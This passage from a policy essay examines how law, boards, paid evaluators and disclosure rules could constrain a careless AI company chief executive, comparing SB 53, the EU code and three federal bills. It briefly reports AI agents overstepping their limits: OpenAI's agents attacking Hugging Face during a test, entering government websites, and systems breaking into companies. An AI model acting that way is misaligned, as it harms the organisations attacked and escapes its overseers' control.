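| Outside evaluators under contract | The company | At once, by narrowing their access | The evaluators, who may have promised confidentiality |
| Evaluators with a legal right of access | Lawmakers, or a lax regulator | Months or years | The evaluators, the same day |
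| Duties to disclose and report incidents | Lawmakers, though managers can break them quietly | Months or years | Perhaps nobody, unless an employee talks |
| Approval before release | The regulator | As fast as the regulator likes | Everyone, because a release is public |

Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A new chief executive would have needed the officer and the board to agree to any change, but could have stopped following the policy without changing it. Outsiders didn't notice when Anthropic paused some of its training in August 2026, and they would find it just as hard to notice a company dropping a precaution.

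A board committee can refuse a chief executive, but it usually depends on managers for its information. At Meta, where Zuckerberg can elect the whole board, such a committee would last only as long as he wanted it to. OpenAI's committee is better protected, because its power to halt a release is part of an agreement with California's attorney general.

Anthropic's Trust would keep a careless chief executive from choosing most of the directors, but it doesn't decide on releases. The trustees would have to learn of a problem and then find directors willing to act on it, which could take months, while a company can release a model in a day. Any change to the Trust's powers would at least be public, because a listed company has to disclose changes to its charter within days.

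### Who pays the evaluator?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that such promises were a step forward, but that the companies decide how far they go. A new chief executive could relocate the evaluators, limit which models they saw, or let their contract run out.

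Even an evaluator who keeps full access has a reason to please the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired and paid its own environmental auditor. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Auditors under the usual system often reported factories as just inside the legal limit when they were over it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do this, and their factories then polluted less.

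The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the rechecking. A judgement about whether a model is dangerous is also harder to verify than a smokestack reading, so the problem is probably worse for AI, where a friendly evaluator has more room to be generous.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, it matters a good deal whether the companies choose and pay those auditors themselves.

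### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models' weights, and organises itself to make sure staff carry out the plan. Companies must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They also need a channel for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and must pass those concerns to officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

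The last rule would work well against a careless chief executive, since the directors would hear what the chief executive might prefer to hide. The framework is easier to get around. A company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. A successor could therefore weaken the framework, release a model the next day, and explain the change to the public weeks later, still within the 30 days. Requiring 30 days' notice before a change would close this gap.

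The company also decides what goes into the framework. Mowshowitz reports that one of Nathan Calvin's nine complaints was that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. A company's lawyers would sensibly do this, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the document it files. But a successor who dropped everything voluntary would fall back on the weaker document.

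New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it after its passage to follow California's approach, but it gives companies less time to report a serious incident, at 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the largest developers, which must tell the office who owns them. Illinois's legislature went further in 2026 with SB 315, whose main novelty, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, is a requirement for independent audits.

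The European Union's AI Act has the most to offer on internal organisation, through its code of practice. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to divide responsibility for risk among separate people:

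- The board, or a committee of it, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Senior managers own the risks that their own teams create.
- At least one member of top management supports and monitors that work without being in charge of the product.
- Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, checks that the system works and reports to the board.

A careless successor could fill these posts with friends, but the EU's AI Office could ask about it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also give the office their safety frameworks, and a report on each model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show that they comply in some other way.

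Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which is the clearest existing example of a legal right of access. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's expected revenue of $65 billion a year, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion. The Commission has only begun to use these powers, so nobody knows yet how firmly it will use them.

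### Three bills in Congress

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus was emerging that regulation should make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. By December 2026, the three main US federal bills went further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, Hashim and colleagues report, and none would override stronger state laws.

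| Bill | Who evaluates the models? | What would a careless successor face? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Licensed private organisations | Outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Licensed private organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards, and tests before internal use as well as release |

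The FRONTIER Act relies most on a company's managers. The fullest account of how it would work, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes the July version. Large developers would write their own frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements, and an auditor would check every year that they had followed those frameworks. The very largest would also hire an independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

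The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this design for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law, so that the rules can change as practices improve. The drawback is that the company writes the plan the verifier starts from and also picks the verifier. The bill's drafters evidently saw the second problem, because they asked Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

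The July version would also let the Secretary suspend a model, even one used only inside a company. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so together they could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. Breaking an order could be a crime and would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. Other breaches would cost up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's expected revenue is about $178 million a day, so a careless chief executive there could accept a $1 million daily fine as a business expense, but probably couldn't dismiss the threat of prosecution.

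A successor would find it much harder to get round the MONITOR Act when releasing a model. The White House can drop the Trump administration's current practice whenever it likes, but Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect write that practice into law. A check made only at release, however, would miss what happens before a company applies for approval. It would have missed the period of about four months when Anthropic had its first Mythos model before general release, and the test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

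The SAFE AI Act would cover that gap. It would also let the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast a developer's capabilities may grow and set how much human oversight its research must keep. Amodei, Altman and a few others now make those choices. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls for rules that ensure Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

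The test should apply to the regulator too, since a careless official could take over the Commerce Department as easily as a careless executive could take over OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement constrains companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a similar complaint about the July bill. The institute's paper also suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to test. Stronger state laws would help, because a new official in Washington can't waive California's.

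### When someone leaves

None of these rules deals directly with a company's dependence on one person, but investors already get some warning of departures. A listed American company must disclose within four business days that its chief executive, finance chief or another of its top officers is leaving, and Anthropic now has to follow this rule. The New York Stock Exchange also requires its companies to have a succession policy that covers emergencies. But the disclosure rule doesn't cover a head of safety unless that person is among the best-paid executives. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led the team preparing for catastrophic risks, to other work, and the public learned about it from the press.

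In other industries, regulators oversee such posts. American airlines must have a director of safety, and must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within 10 days if that person changes or the post becomes vacant. British financial companies must notify regulators when a senior manager leaves, give the successor the information they need to do the job, and get the regulators' approval for the successor. Someone can fill in without approval for up to 12 weeks.

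Private investment funds have a tougher arrangement, created by contract rather than by law. Many fund agreements name the managers investors are relying on. If one of them leaves, the fund can't make new investments until the investors accept a replacement. An AI company could similarly agree not to release a new frontier model while it had no head of safety. A careless new chief executive would then have to hire somebody credible before speeding up. But if the clause were only in the company's own policy, the new chief executive could delete it.

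SB 53 and the EU code don't require companies to tell a regulator when a safety lead leaves, and neither the July summary of the FRONTIER Act nor the published accounts of the other two bills mention such a duty. It would take little work. If five companies each named three safety lead posts, and people stayed for two years on average, a regulator would get seven or eight notices a year. Most departures would be innocent, but the notices would be useful because the regulator could talk privately with the person leaving, who knows more than almost anyone about what the company had stopped doing.

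### Do stories about people weaken support for rules?

If the public thinks AI safety depends on the character of chief executives, it might want better chief executives rather than better laws. The evidence for this comes from other subjects and is weaker than it first looks.

*Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, is the classic work on how television news affects whom viewers hold responsible for a problem. It distinguishes "episodic" news, which shows a particular case, from "thematic" news, which gives the background. In a series of experiments, Iyengar showed local people in New York State a tape of ordinary news items in which he had varied one story. For instance, some saw a report about a poor person and others saw one on poverty across the country. He then asked open questions about what caused the problem and who should fix it. People who saw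 a particular case were more inclined to hold individuals responsible, and those who saw the background were more inclined to blame society and government. The effect was clear for poverty but almost absent for unemployment, which viewers blamed on the economy either way.

Critics have pointed out that his groups were small, that he questioned people straight after the broadcast, and that two news stories differ in more than their frame. Kimberly Gross (2008) tested newspaper columns arguing against mandatory prison sentences. Background information was more persuasive overall, but the story of one prisoner aroused stronger feelings, and those feelings moved some readers towards the columnist's view.

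A larger difficulty is that the person in Iyengar's episodic stories was usually suffering from the problem. A viewer who blames a poor man for his poverty has no reason to want a new law, but a reader who blames Altman for a dangerous release may well want a law that restrains him. The public blamed well-known executives for the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within about five weeks of WorldCom's confession.

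In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a milder policy, which was to enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. They ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Support for the tax recovered when the researchers explained how little the milder policy would achieve, which suggests that people had hoped for a painless fix.

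In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), Nick Chater and Loewenstein build on this to argue more broadly that behavioural scientists, themselves included, have put too much effort into policies that try to change individuals rather than the system. They add that companies benefit from this focus, citing examples such as BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. They argue from cases rather than an experiment, and some scholars who replied in the same journal objected that the two kinds of policy often support each other. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that drawing attention to people's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and sometimes increased it.

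For AI, the mild alternative is probably a company's voluntary promise, such as inviting evaluators in. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested something close to this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Voters, activists and officials became less supportive of strict government rules after being told that companies had adopted modest environmental programmes of their own, most of all when the whole industry had joined in. If this carries over to AI, a promise that Amodei makes and Altman copies could weaken support for a law more than one that only Amodei makes.

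No published experiment seems to have tested either idea on AI safety. An experiment could give people the same account of OpenAI's agents entering government websites, with an explanation based on Altman, one based on the AI race, or none, and then ask whether they support requiring approval before release. Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A fourth version could add a voluntary promise by the company.

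Events in 2026 suggest that personal stories did not hold back the bills. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, Senator Adam Schiff cited that week's warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and the coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September named whistleblowers' accounts as a reason for binding standards. AI systems had also broken into real companies that summer, so it is impossible to say how much the personal stories added. Coxon blamed the AI race rather than one bad chief executive, which may be why his story supported the case for rules.

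### Lobbying, delay and acting first

Executives help to write the law, so it is not a safeguard independent of their influence. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each proposed a regulator in 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that the people with most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it arguably made it legally harder to block a dangerous model.

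That shows what the company wanted, but Congress hasn't followed it so far. All three December bills are tougher than Anthropic's draft as Hashim describes it. They also moved away from what the industry usually wants on state law. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By December, no leading bill overrode stronger state laws. Amodei says Anthropic also argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and that other interests prevented it. None of this rules out quieter lobbying over the details, such as who pays the verifier.

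Delay is the more serious objection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress can move faster, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, but an introduced bill still has to pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until the middle of 2028. The Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once, but company leaders would still make most of the decisions until the rest took effect.

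A good leader can act before a law requires it, and may shape the law that follows. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, more than two years before California made them compulsory. In September 2026, soon after Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, Schiff called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at every company. If such a law passes, Amodei will deserve some of the credit for safety at OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Lawmakers can also copy the weaknesses of the first companies' measures. Each company wrote its own early framework, and California's law, SB 53, still has companies write their own.
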